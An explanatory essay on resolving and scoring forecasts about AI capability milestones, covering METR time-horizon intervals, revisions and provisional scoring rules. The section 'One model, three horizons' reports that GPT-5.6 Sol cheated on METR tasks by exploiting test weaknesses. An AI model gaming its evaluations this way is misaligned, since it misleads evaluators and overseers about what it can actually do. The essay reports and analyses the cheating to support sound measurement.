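The answer flipped in January, but the evidence changed much less. We can estimate the change in the evidence by converting each interval into a probability that the true horizon is at least 300 minutes.

Errors in a time horizon are multiplicative, so it makes sense to work with logarithms. The intervals also extend much further upwards than downwards. A split log-normal distribution allows for both. It puts half the probability on each side of METR's estimate and gives each side its own standard deviation, chosen so that the end of the 95% interval on that side is 1.96 standard deviations from the estimate.

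| Step | First estimate | January estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 289 | 320 |
| End of the interval on the same side as 300 | 1,225 | 170 |
| Standard deviation on that side | ln(1,225/289) / 1.96 = 0.737 | ln(320/170) / 1.96 = 0.323 |
| Distance from the estimate to 300 | ln(300/289) = 0.037 | ln(320/300) = 0.065 |
| The same distance in standard deviations | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Probability of at least 300 minutes | 48% | 58% |

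The new estimate changed a No to a Yes but moved the probability by only ten percentage points. If the March correction lowered the estimate and both ends of the interval by the full 20%, the probability would fall to about 35%.

This method treats the bootstrap interval as a probability distribution for the true horizon, which is only an approximation. The interval describes how the estimate would vary with other tasks, and someone who knows the model may have good reasons to disagree with it. When METR published the first estimate, it said it would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours, although the interval reached that far. In a later note for METR, one of the method's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, which is close to what a probability of 48% or 58% expresses.

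Other revisions changed the evidence much more. METR revised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes (68–281) to 214 (117–480). A question about whether GPT-5 reached three hours also flips from No to Yes, but the same calculation moves the probability from 23% to 71%. Someone who sees only the two resolutions would think GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had been equally close calls.

### Thresholds inside the interval

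The case of Opus 4.5 is typical, because METR's error bars have historically covered a factor of about two in each direction. The January interval for Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, covers a little over two doublings. METR has found that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the interval spans about six to nine months of progress, so any given threshold is likely to fall within the best model's interval for much of a year.

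A question's author could require the lower end of the interval to clear the threshold. Opus 4.5 would then get a No in both versions, so the result would at least be stable. But with an interval shaped like the January one, a model would need an estimate of about 9.4 hours before the lower end reached five. At METR's recent doubling times, that would delay a Yes by around three to four months. This rule is reasonable for someone who must be nearly sure that a model can do five-hour tasks, for example before relying on it, but it would make forecasters who judged the models correctly look too optimistic.

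It's usually better to keep METR's estimate as the rule and record the interval next to the answer. Forecasters can also give a range for the horizon instead of a probability for one threshold, so a 10% revision changes their scores only slightly. If the question needs a Yes or No, one could score the forecast against the 58% instead of against 1.

The later Claude Opus 4.6 has a published horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, one minute short of a 12-hour threshold. METR recalculated the figure in several defensible ways, so there is a lot of room for disagreement even without new tests.

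| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The 50% horizon drops to nine hours even though counting extra successes improves the model's record. The formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fit can only account for this by flattening the whole curve, which pushes the 50% point further out. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon shrinks while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

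The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, whose task descriptions and solutions are public. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half of its attempts. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on the solutions, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks that the model is simply good at this kind of task and that a handful of tasks can change a horizon a lot.

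METR generally found that reasonable alternatives stay within its published intervals. This supports the long-run trend, because old and new models are many doublings apart, but it doesn't help a forecaster whose score depends on whether 11 hours 59 minutes counts as 12 hours.

### One model, three horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) tested the model for OpenAI and published the results on 26 June. It detected cheating, which includes exploiting weaknesses in the test, at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. Tabbit (2026) lists the results for three ways of treating these runs and gives intervals for two of them.

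| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| A third treatment, presumably leaving the attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not listed |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work. Figures like this come from extending the curve far beyond the data. METR's longest tasks take people less than 30 hours, so the test can't show whether a model could do a six-year project.

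If a model's success rate falls with task length as fast as Opus 4.6's does, with β at about 0.6, then its success rate on eight-hour tasks determines its horizon.

| Success on eight-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 55% | 11 hours |
| 80% | 82 hours |
| 89% | About 270 hours |

When the success rate rises from 80% to 89%, the horizon more than triples. METR has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so changing the result on three of them could make this difference. Sol's curve may have a different slope, but the same mechanism explains how a rule about cheating can change Sol's horizon from 11 hours to 270.

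Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a score of 11.3 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* notes that counting it as success puts the score outside the range where METR considers its test reliable. Counting cheating as failure is the best default for a forecast, since a model that finds a way around a task hasn't shown that it can do it. But this rule may understate what Sol can do, because Sol might have completed some of those tasks honestly without the loophole. The 11.3-hour score also depends on METR catching the cheating, since any it missed still counts as success.

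The record for this result should also mention that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, because METR had received sensitive information for the test. That requirement matters to forecasters who worry about unpublished results. METR still ran the test itself and published an unflattering finding about cheating, so the result is much better evidence than a claim from OpenAI alone.

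### Readings above 16 hours

By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its online tracker. It put the model's 50% horizon at probably at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

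A question's author should treat such a reading as "at least 16 hours" and ignore any larger number from the curve. Mythos Preview's result then settles a question about a 12-hour horizon but leaves one about 24 hours open. The 24-hour question should not resolve No, because the model may well have a horizon that long,, nor should it resolve Yes just because a chart shows 71 hours. A question about anything above 16 hours needs longer tasks, so its author should require a future version of the test and accept that that version may not exist by the deadline.

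### If METR stops publishing

An 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it stays within the test's range for longer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, asked them to predict the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. In May, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, 18 minutes short of that forecast with almost eight months left in the year.

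METR then added nothing to the tracker for at least three months. In mid-August, the latest entry in its log was still Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 were all missing. METR publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable, but it doesn't promise to test every model and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones.

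If METR publishes no higher figure, the resolver has to decide what 3 hours 6 minutes means.

| Best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | If the last published figure is final | If it is a lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| At least 3.4 hours | No | Open |
| At least 6 hours | No | Open |

Treating the last figure as final would give the experts an error of only 9%, which could be badly misleading. If the 80% horizon doubled every 131 days from 8 May, it would reach almost 11 hours by the end of the year. Even with the slower doubling time of 196 days that METR found for the whole period since 2019, it would pass seven hours. Both doubling times are for the 50% horizon, though METR finds very similar trends for the two horizons. At either rate, the experts' median would be too low by a factor of two or three, but the score would not show this without a newer figure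 from METR.

Annulling the question if METR stops has a different problem. METR is most likely to stop when models have outgrown its tasks, and then the true answer is probably Yes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that some model will pass 3.4 hours. If one does, she expects METR to publish the result only half the time. If none does, METR will certainly publish enough to show it. The question then has a 40% chance of Yes, a 20% chance of No and a 40% chance of annulment. Her best forecast is therefore 40/60, or 67%, rather than the 80% she believes. If METR's last figure decided the question instead, her best forecast would be 40%.

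Another organisation could take over the measurement, but its time horizons might not be comparable with METR's. It wouldn't have METR's private tasks, and other tasks can give very different horizons. When METR applied its method to work that requires looking at a computer screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A replacement should therefore use software tasks, time people in the same way, and test several models that METR has already measured. If its horizons for those models are about twice as long as METR's, a resolver could halve its result for a new model. If the ratio varies widely from model to model, a resolver can't use the replacement to settle a close question.

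The author should also specify how to fit the curve. METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. METR points out that improving on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the curve. METR also found that reasonable alternative curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. If that also applies to Mythos Preview, a change of formula alone could take its 80% horizon past 3.4 hours.

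For the Forecasting Research Institute's question, a fair rule would count the highest 80% horizon METR publishes by 31 March 2027 for any model that was public by 31 December 2026, calculated with the formula METR used in May. The three months give METR time to test a model, which takes one to two weeks or more, and allow for some delay in publishing. If METR tests no leading model released in the second half of 2026, 3 hours 6 minutes should count only as a lower limit. Questions about three hours could still resolve Yes, but questions about higher thresholds would stay open until METR or a replacement named in advance had tested one of those models.

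## Scoring a forecast before the claim is confirmed

When a question stays open for months, its forecasters have no score to learn from. A provisional score gives them feedback until someone confirms the outcome and a final score replaces it. The simplest way to calculate a provisional score uses only the forecast, while others rely on a judge, known error rates or other forecasters.

For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that a model will top the engineering exam. The developer has reported a top score, but no examiner has checked it.

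### Showing both possible scores

The most cautious choice is to leave the question open and publish both possible scores. For a 70% forecast, these are 0.09 if examiners confirm the claim and 0.49 if they reject it. This avoids having to judge the claim, but the range is often wide. For a forecast p, the width of the range is |2p − 1|, which is zero at 50%, 0.4 at 70% and 0.9 at 95%. The most confident forecasters therefore know the least about their final score until the claim is settled.

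Publishing only the ranges can also hide a clear lead. Suppose Anna and Ben have answered the same 20 questions. On the 15 that have resolved, Anna's mean Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.21. On each of the five open questions, Anna said 70% and Ben said 60%.

| If the five open claims are | Anna's mean over 20 | Ben's mean over 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 0.1425 | 0.1975 |
| All false | 0.2425 | 0.2475 |

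Anna is ahead in both rows, and she would also be ahead if only some of the claims were true. Her lead holds under every outcome, even though the two ranges overlap. Organisers should therefore compare forecasters under the same outcomes, which sometimes settles a ranking long before the questions resolve.

### Scoring against a judge's probability

Someone who needs a single number can ask a judge how likely the claim is to be true. Let p be the forecast and q the judge's probability (the proof in the first section used these letters differently). The forecast will score (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. The provisional score is the average of the two, weighted by the judge's probability:

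q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If the judge gives the exam claim a 66% chance, the 70% forecast scores 0.04² + 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.226. By the same formula, a 60% forecast on the question about Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon scores 0.244, using the 58% calculated from METR's January interval.

The term q(1 − q) is the same for every forecaster, so the ranking depends only on how close each forecast is to the judge's number. This rewards forecasters for predicting the judge's number. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure of the claim because she knows the exam well, but expects the judge to say 66%. If she is right about the judge, she scores 0.309 by reporting 95% and a better 0.224 by reporting 66%. If the claim turns out to be true, her honest forecast of 95% would score 0.0025 against the actual outcome.

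The problem goes away if the judge is honest and knows everything the forecaster knows, and more. Suppose the forecaster puts the claim at 70% and expects the judge to examine the model's scripts. She thinks this has a two-thirds chance of raising the judge's probability to 95% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 20%. On average, she expects the judge to report 70%, which matches her own belief, so she has no reason to report anything else. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) relies on this known result and also shows that it fails when the judge doesn't know what the forecaster knows. The forecaster should then expect the judge's number to be closer to what an outsider would say, and she gains by moving her forecast in that direction.

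A good judge has no stake in the result, has access to the developer's materials, and reads the forecasters' reasons before giving a probability. The judge can sensibly start from the observed confirmation rate for similar claims. It also helps to replace the provisional score once the claim has been checked, because a forecaster who cares about her final record then gains nothing by flattering the judge. She still gains from flattery if prizes depend on the provisional score or if nobody ever checks the claim.

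### Correcting for known error rates

Surrogate scoring works without a judge but requires two error rates. The false-report rate, a, is the chance that someone reports a milestone when no model has reached it. The missed-report rate, b, is the chance that nobody reports it when a model has. A "reported No" here usually means the deadline passed without an announcement.

Suppose a, the chance that a No is reported as a Yes, is 20%, and b, the chance that a Yes is reported as a No, is 10%. Scoring every report as the truth would reward forecasters for predicting the report, so even someone certain of the answer would do best to forecast 90% if it is Yes and 20% if it is No. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains that errors in the outcomes generally favour more spread-out forecasts.

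Reporting errors can also rank the worse forecaster first. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) discusses this result, which comes from Ferro (2017). Suppose models reach 95% of a set of milestones, and one person gives each milestone a 95% chance while another gives each 85%. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.048 and 0.058 against the truth, so the first person is the better forecaster, but against the reports they are 0.124 and 0.117, which ranks the second person first.

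Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct for this with a formula from machine learning, where researchers use it to train models on partly mislabelled data. Let s₁ be the forecast's Brier score if the answer is Yes and s₀ its score if the answer is No. The surrogate scores are

- for a reported Yes: [(1 − a)s₁ − b·s₀] / (1 − a − b)
- for a reported No: [(1 − b)s₀ − a·s₁] / (1 − a − b).

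To see why this works, suppose a model really has reached the milestone. A report then appears with probability 1 − b and fails to appear with probability b. Leaving the denominator aside for a moment, the expected score is

(1 − b)[(1 − a)s₁ − b·s₀] + b[(1 − b)s₀ − a·s₁].

The two terms in s₀ cancel, leaving s₁ multiplied by (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab, which equals 1 − a − b. Dividing by the denominator gives s₁, the true score. If no model has reached the milestone, a report has probability a and no report has probability 1 − a. The terms in s₁ then cancel in the same way, leaving s₀. The expected surrogate score therefore equals the true score in both cases, so a forecaster still gets the best expected score by stating what she believes.

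For the 70% forecast, s₁ is 0.09 and s₀ is 0.49. With the rates above, a reported Yes scores (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.49) / 0.7 = 0.033. A reported No scores (0.9 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.7 = 0.604. If the model really topped the exam, the average score is 0.9 × 0.033 + 0.1 × 0.604 = 0.09, which equals s₁.

| Forecast | Surrogate score if reported | Surrogate score if not reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.924 | −0.219 |
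| 30% | 0.547 | −0.024 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.033 | 0.604 |
| 90% | −0.104 | 1.039 |

Some of these scores are below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for a real Brier score. They are necessary to make the average correct. For example, if a model has reached the milestone, the 90% forecast should average 0.01. But one time in ten there is no report and the forecast scores 1.039, so it has to score below 0 the other nine times.

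A single surrogate score is therefore an unreliable measure of a forecast's accuracy, and organisers should publish only averages over many questions. For 70% forecasts, the standard deviation of one score is 0.17 if a model has reached the milestone and 0.23 if not. Averaging over 20 independent questions reduces this to about 0.04 or 0.05, which can still change the order of two similar forecasters. Liu and Chen show that the variance grows as a + b approaches 1. If a were 50% and b were 30%, the standard deviation for a milestone that no model had reached would be 1.0. When a + b equals 1, the formula divides by zero, and a report provides no information because it is equally likely whether or not a model has reached the milestone.

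The correction also depends on having the right rates. Suppose organisers assume a false-report rate of 20% when it is really 40%. When no model has reached the milestone, the 70% forecast gets 0.376 on average instead of 0.49, and a 95% forecast gets 0.65 instead of 0.90. Underestimating the rate therefore reduces the penalty for optimistic forecasts, and the reduction is larger for more confident ones. It also gives forecasters a reason to overstate their probabilities. A forecaster who knew that no model had reached the milestone would get the best average score by saying 29% instead of 0%.

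The two rates are hard to estimate for AI milestones because they probably vary a lot between types of claim, such as Lean proofs and record exam scores. They should therefore come from claims of the same type. If there are too few of those, it is better to use a judge.

### The false-report rate is not the share of false reports

People easily confuse the false-report rate with the chance that a reported claim is false. Suppose the error rates above apply to 100 milestone questions, and models have reached 30 of the milestones.

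| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reached it | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| No model reached it | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The false-report rate is 14 out of 70, or 20%. But 14 of the 41 reports (34%) are false, so a reported claim is true only about 66% of the time, which is the probability the judge gave above. The share of reports that are true also depends on how hard the milestones are. With the same error rates, a reported claim would be true 33% of the time if models had reached 10% of the milestones, and 91% of the time if they had reached 70%.

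If organisers put 34% into the surrogate formula instead of 20%, a 70% forecast on a milestone that no model has reached gets an average score of 0.59 instead of 0.49. This mistake is easy to make because checking only the announced claims gives 34%. To get 20%, organisers also need to know how many milestones passed without either a success or a report.

The table also shows why the same 70% forecast gets 0.226 from the judge and 0.033 from the surrogate formula after the same report. The judge's score estimates the final score given that report, while the surrogate score is only meant to be right on average. Someone who said 70% on all 100 questions would average 0.37 under either method, which is also her true average. The judge's score is much easier to interpret for a single claim, but the surrogate can be used over many claims without knowing the base rate.

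### Predicting other forecasters

Without a suitable judge or a reliable pair of error rates, organisers can compare forecasters with one another. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters work in separate groups, and each group scores well if its median forecast is close to another group's. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on when they can't consult each other. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

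*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of the method. In the first, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten tasks. Some, under a proper scoring rule, earned more for predicting the outcomes. Others, under reciprocal scoring, earned more for predicting what a team of "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record, would say. A control group had no such incentive. Reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as direct scoring, and both did better than the control group.

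In the second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how different policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar. Nobody can observe what would have happened under policies governments didn't adopt, so the study shows the method is practical but not that the estimates were right.

The first study is encouraging, but Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that it didn't really test reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted the forecasts of experts rather than those of a group like their own. They may have trusted the experts to be close to the truth, and the experts were scored on real outcomes. Two groups of skilled forecasters predicting each other might behave differently and be better at colluding. For an AI milestone, the study suggests that ordinary forecasters can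 usefully predict the forecasts of a strong reference team, as long as that team has a reason to be accurate.

Other tests have had mixed results. Lehmann describes a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues in which scoring people against the group's combined forecast improved their accuracy on unlikely events as much as the Brier score did. In a 2018 study by Court and colleagues, people earned more if their forecasts of Australian films' box-office revenue were closer to the median. They beat random guessing, but they were much more accurate on other questions scored against real outcomes. Those questions may have been easier.

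Part of the benefit may also come from the instructions rather than the scoring. Lehmann reports an experiment in which people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when they didn't have to pay. Another group said 47% after the experimenters told them that honest answers would earn the most. People who had to pay gave 44%. If telling people that honesty earns the most has such a large effect, a good result for a complicated scoring method doesn't prove that its mathematics caused the improvement.

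Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. He also notes that direct scoring is better whenever the truth is available. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring for topics where objective scores are hard to get, such as long-range scenarios. But an examiner may settle most milestone claims within months, so there is little reason to let agreement among forecasters decide the final score.

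### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The most serious objection to these methods is that forecasters may coordinate on an answer unrelated to the truth, even without talking to each other. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert whose pay depends on matching other people's answers may therefore say Florida.

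They also describe graders who can either judge an essay's quality or check only how well written it is. In their model, a grader judges quality correctly 70% of the time and writing correctly 90% of the time. Two graders who judge quality will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while two who check only the writing will agree 82% of the time. If the graders' pay depends on agreement, they earn more by checking only the writing, even though that is less useful.

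A developer's announcement creates the same temptation. Every forecaster has seen the headline, but few have read the footnote disclosing that the model had several attempts. A forecaster who has read it may expect that the reference group has not, and may score better by ignoring what she knows. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest asking people for their own answer and also for what less informed people would say. They assume that experts can predict beginners' answers but not the other way round. An organiser could ask, "How likely is the claim to be true, and what would someone who had read only the announcement say?" A large gap between the two answers would at least be a sign that the headline may be misleading.

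People do coordinate in practice. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers received a simple signal, reported it, and were paid according to how their reports compared with those of others. They soon settled on false reports that paid better, while a control group with fixed pay was more honest. Coordination was unusually easy because the workers played many rounds and could see the possible payoffs, but honesty was easy too, since nobody had to do any research. The experiment shows that a badly designed reward can be worse than none, but not that forecasters would always collude.

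### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues try to fix these incentives by ensuring that whoever sets the reference forecast knows more than the others. In their self-resolving market, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and state their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. When it ends, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. The final few participants get a flat fee, and everyone else earns money according to how much they improved on the previous forecast.

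The market measures improvement with a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better. Suppose the previous forecast was 50%, a forecaster raises it to 70%, and the last forecast is 80%. Her score is

0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.167.

If the last forecast is 40%, the forecaster gets −0.172. Someone who repeats the previous forecast gets zero. This removes one way of gaming the market, because forecasters earn nothing by all giving the same answer.

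A forecaster could still try to mislead the people who forecast after her. If they move towards her exaggerated forecast, it will look more accurate than it was when scored against the last forecast. The flat-fee participants protect against this, because their own information gradually outweighs hers. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many people are enough. If each has independent evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, 45 later forecasters guarantee that the gap between her honest belief and what she expects the last forecast to be averages at most one percentage point. If the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, 11 are enough. Many AI questions attract fewer people than that. The Metaculus question about the Loebner Prize had only five forecasters.

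The proof also requires that forecasters start with the same beliefs, update them perfectly, and know that everyone else does too. Their evidence must also be independent given the truth, which is a problem for a newly announced AI result because everyone's main evidence is the same announcement. If the announcement is misleading, the fiftieth forecaster may know no more than the first. Even when the conditions hold, honesty is guaranteed to be a forecaster's best strategy only if the others are honest. Srinivasan and colleagues describe tests with real people as the most important next step, so these markets are not yet a reliable way to score milestone claims.

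### Thousands of claims, few re-tests

Replication Markets is the closest large-scale precedent for scoring claims that mostly go unchecked. It was part of a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to estimate how far people can trust published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. It was one of two teams that asked crowds to rate more than 6,000 claims (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020, *Replication Markets*). Other researchers planned to re-test only about 250 of the claims, around 100 with newly collected data and 150 with existing data.

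Participants first answered a survey about how likely each claim was to replicate, then traded on the same claims for two weeks. In the first round of 300 claims, 218 people made 1,729 trades. Re-test results would take a year or more to arrive, and the team worried that people would lose interest, so it awarded monthly prizes based on surrogate scores for the survey answers.

The team didn't know the error rates, so it estimated them from the forecasts. Liu and Chen's original method shows how this is possible. In the earlier example of 100 milestones, if independent forecasters each answer Yes or No with the same 20% and 10% error rates, a randomly chosen forecaster says Yes to 41% of the questions. Two forecasters both say Yes to 27%, and three all say Yes to 22%. If their answers had nothing to do with the truth, two would both say Yes to only 17% and three to 7%. The extra agreement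 shows how much they know. One can calculate both error rates and the base rate from the three observed percentages (41%, 27% and 22%) if one knows whether most of the true answers are Yes or No. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) describes a later version that combines everyone's predictions into a stand-in for the truth and estimates the stand-in's error rates.

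Liu and Chen tested their method on seven sets of human judgements and on data from a forecasting competition. It ranked people in a similar order to the true scores, and its estimates of their average Brier scores were close. But the calculation depends on forecasters making independent mistakes. If everyone copied the same announcements and said Yes to the same 41 milestones, all three percentages would be 41%. The equations would then give error rates of zero, even though 14 of the announcements were false.

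Liu and colleagues report that the monthly prizes increased participation. The survey forecasts, weighted by surrogate scores, also agreed closely with the market prices, but many of the same people took part in both and could have made the same mistakes, which weakens this evidence. The team says it can't claim much about whether it found the best forecasters. In four earlier projects, similar markets correctly predicted the results of 73% of 104 re-tested studies. Such forecasts are useful, but at that rate they would be wrong about more than a quarter of the claims if they replaced re-tests.

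For AI milestones, the experience supports giving forecasters small, frequent rewards for taking part, but it doesn't show that surrogate scores can be used to identify the best forecaster.

### Auditing some claims at random

Checking a few claims at random gives forecasters a reason to be honest about all of them. Suppose organisers check each claim with a probability of 5% and score only the forecasts on the claims they check. A forecaster can't tell which claims they will choose. Her expected Brier score is 5% of what it would be if they checked every claim, so she still minimises it by reporting her true belief. Lehmann gives the example of asking people whether ten studies will replicate. As long as there is a chance that at least one will be re-tested and scored, they do best to answer honestly about all ten.

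The incentive is much weaker, though. A forecaster who believes 60% but reports 90% would normally add 0.09 to her expected score. If each claim has only a 5% chance of being checked, she adds just 0.0045, so she has little reason to research the claim. Replication Markets increased the payoffs on checked claims to make up for the low chance of selection.

The auditors must choose claims at random, with every claim having some chance of being picked. If forecasters can guess which claims will be audited, they will put their effort into those. If their forecasts affect the choice, they can also try to steer the auditors towards questions on which they expect to do well. The sample should include milestones that nobody has reported, which auditors would have to check by testing the available models themselves. It would then provide both error rates for surrogate scoring, not just the share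 of announcements that are true.

Audits can also make the announcements more honest. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies a home exam in which students report their own marks and the teacher can call some of them in to verify those marks. The teacher wants accurate final grades with as few checks as possible, and must never punish an honest student.

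Their solution uses a cutoff, c, and a maximum penalty, z. A student who reports a mark at or below the cutoff gets the cutoff as her grade, without a check. If she reports a higher mark t, the teacher checks it with probability (t − c)/(t + z). She keeps the mark if it is true and gets −z if it isn't. With this probability, the expected grade from any lie above the cutoff is

t − (t + z) × (t − c)/(t + z) = c.

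A student who lies therefore gets the cutoff on average, however high a mark she reports, and an honest student gets at least that. If the cutoff is 0.6 and the worst possible grade is zero, the teacher checks 14% of students who report 0.7 and 40% of those who report a perfect 1.0. The trade-off for checking fewer students is that those below the cutoff get a better grade than they deserve.

Meir and colleagues prove that no other method that meets their conditions can improve on both the accuracy and the number of checks. Using the distribution of SAT scores, they calculate that a teacher could check only 20% of students and still keep average grade inflation below 5%. This figure does not come from an experiment with real students.

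A leaderboard's operators could treat developers in the same way, listing modest scores without a check and auditing higher ones more often. Milestone claims would usually be near the top, where audits are most likely. But the proof assumes developers care only about the final listing. A company that gets a week of headlines and new investment from a false record may not mind losing its place later. The operators would have to withhold the score until they had decided whether to audit it, and they couldn't stop the company from announcing it elsewhere.

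The method also assumes that a check always reveals the true mark. An AI model can score differently each time it takes a test, so an honest developer might fail an audit by bad luck. Meir and colleagues offer a version for such noisy checks, in which the grade depends on both the reported and the observed score. This version either requires more checks or gives less accurate grades. In its simplest form, with students' abilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the teacher checks half the students and the grades are still too high by 1/12 on average.

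They also show that if the teacher applies a proper scoring rule to the students she checks and gives the others roughly what they reported, honesty is the best policy only if she checks everyone. Forecasting organisers could make a similar mistake by giving unaudited forecasts a provisional score that improves with boldness. Unaudited forecasts should get no score, or the same fixed score whatever the forecaster said.

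### Choosing a provisional score and replacing it

The right choice depends mainly on how soon a check will come and on what organisers know about similar claims.

| Situation | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Examiners should finish within a few weeks | Both possible scores |
| One important claim, and an informed judge with no stake in it | The score against the judge's probability, next to both possible scores |
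| Many similar claims, with error rates from random audits | The average surrogate score, but no individual ones |
| No check in sight, no suitable judge and no known error rates | Both possible scores, plus a comparison with a strong reference team as feedback |

Organisers should audit some claims at random in all four situations if they have the resources, since audits improve every other method. They should choose the provisional scoring method before the question opens and use it for everyone who answers. If they wait until a developer announces a result, they can pick the method that makes their favourite forecasters look good.

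Each provisional score needs a label, a date, and the judge's probability or the error rates behind it. If the judge learns something new, for example that the model had seen the exam questions, the organisers should recalculate every score that depends on that probability and keep the old figure in the claim record. They can base small participation prizes on provisional scores, but should award the main prizes only on final scores.

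When the question resolves, the ordinary Brier score completely replaces the provisional score. Averaging the two would let the judge's opinion keep affecting the score after resolution. In the exam example, the 70% forecast has a provisional score of 0.226 after the developer's report in December. If examiners confirm the result in February, the score becomes 0.09. If the confirmation window closes on 31 March without a result from any examiner, the question resolves No under its rules and the score becomes 0.49, even if the judge still thinks the claim is probably true.

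## Judging calibration while many claims are still open

A provisional score applies to a single open question, but calibration describes a whole set of forecasts, many of which may still be open. Measuring calibration on only the resolved questions is misleading for milestone forecasts, because a question about whether a model will reach a milestone "by 2028" can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline but usually can't resolve No until the deadline passes.

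### Why the first answers are Yes

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, each about whether a model will reach some milestone within four years. She gives each a 40% chance and is well calibrated, since models will reach 40 of the milestones, ten in each year. After two years, 20 questions have resolved Yes, none has resolved No, and 80 are open. Statisticians call the open questions censored, because we know only that nobody has observed those events so far. Among the resolved questions, events she gave a 40% chance happened 100% of the time.

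Few people would trust a record without a single No, but the problem is harder to spot when a record mixes long questions with short ones. Suppose the forecaster also gave 40% to 100 one-year questions that opened on the same day. These have all expired, 40 with a Yes and 60 with a No. Adding the 20 Yeses from the long questions gives 60 Yeses and 60 Noes, so events she gave 40% seem to happen 50% of the time.

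| Time since the questions opened | Yes | No | Open | Share of Yes among resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 60 | 90 | 45% |
| 2 years | 60 | 60 | 80 | 50% |
| 3 years | 70 | 60 | 70 | 54% |
| Just before the four-year deadline | 80 | 60 | 60 | 57% |
| Just after it | 80 | 120 | 0 | 40% |

The error grows as more answers come in, then disappears when 60 Noes arrive on the same day.

Scoring only the resolved questions can also put the wrong forecaster first. Suppose one forecaster gives 40% on each of 200 questions and her rival gives 50%. After two years, half of the resolved questions have come true, so he looks perfectly calibrated. His mean Brier score on them is 0.25 and hers is 0.26, where lower is better. Once all 200 questions have resolved, her score is 0.24 and his is still 0.25.

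The direction of the error depends on how the questions are worded. If they ask whether a benchmark will remain unsolved until 2028, they can only resolve early as No, so the forecasts look too high instead of too low. A question about whether a particular company will be the first to reach a milestone can resolve early as Yes or No, so the direction is hard to predict.

### How much it matters in real records

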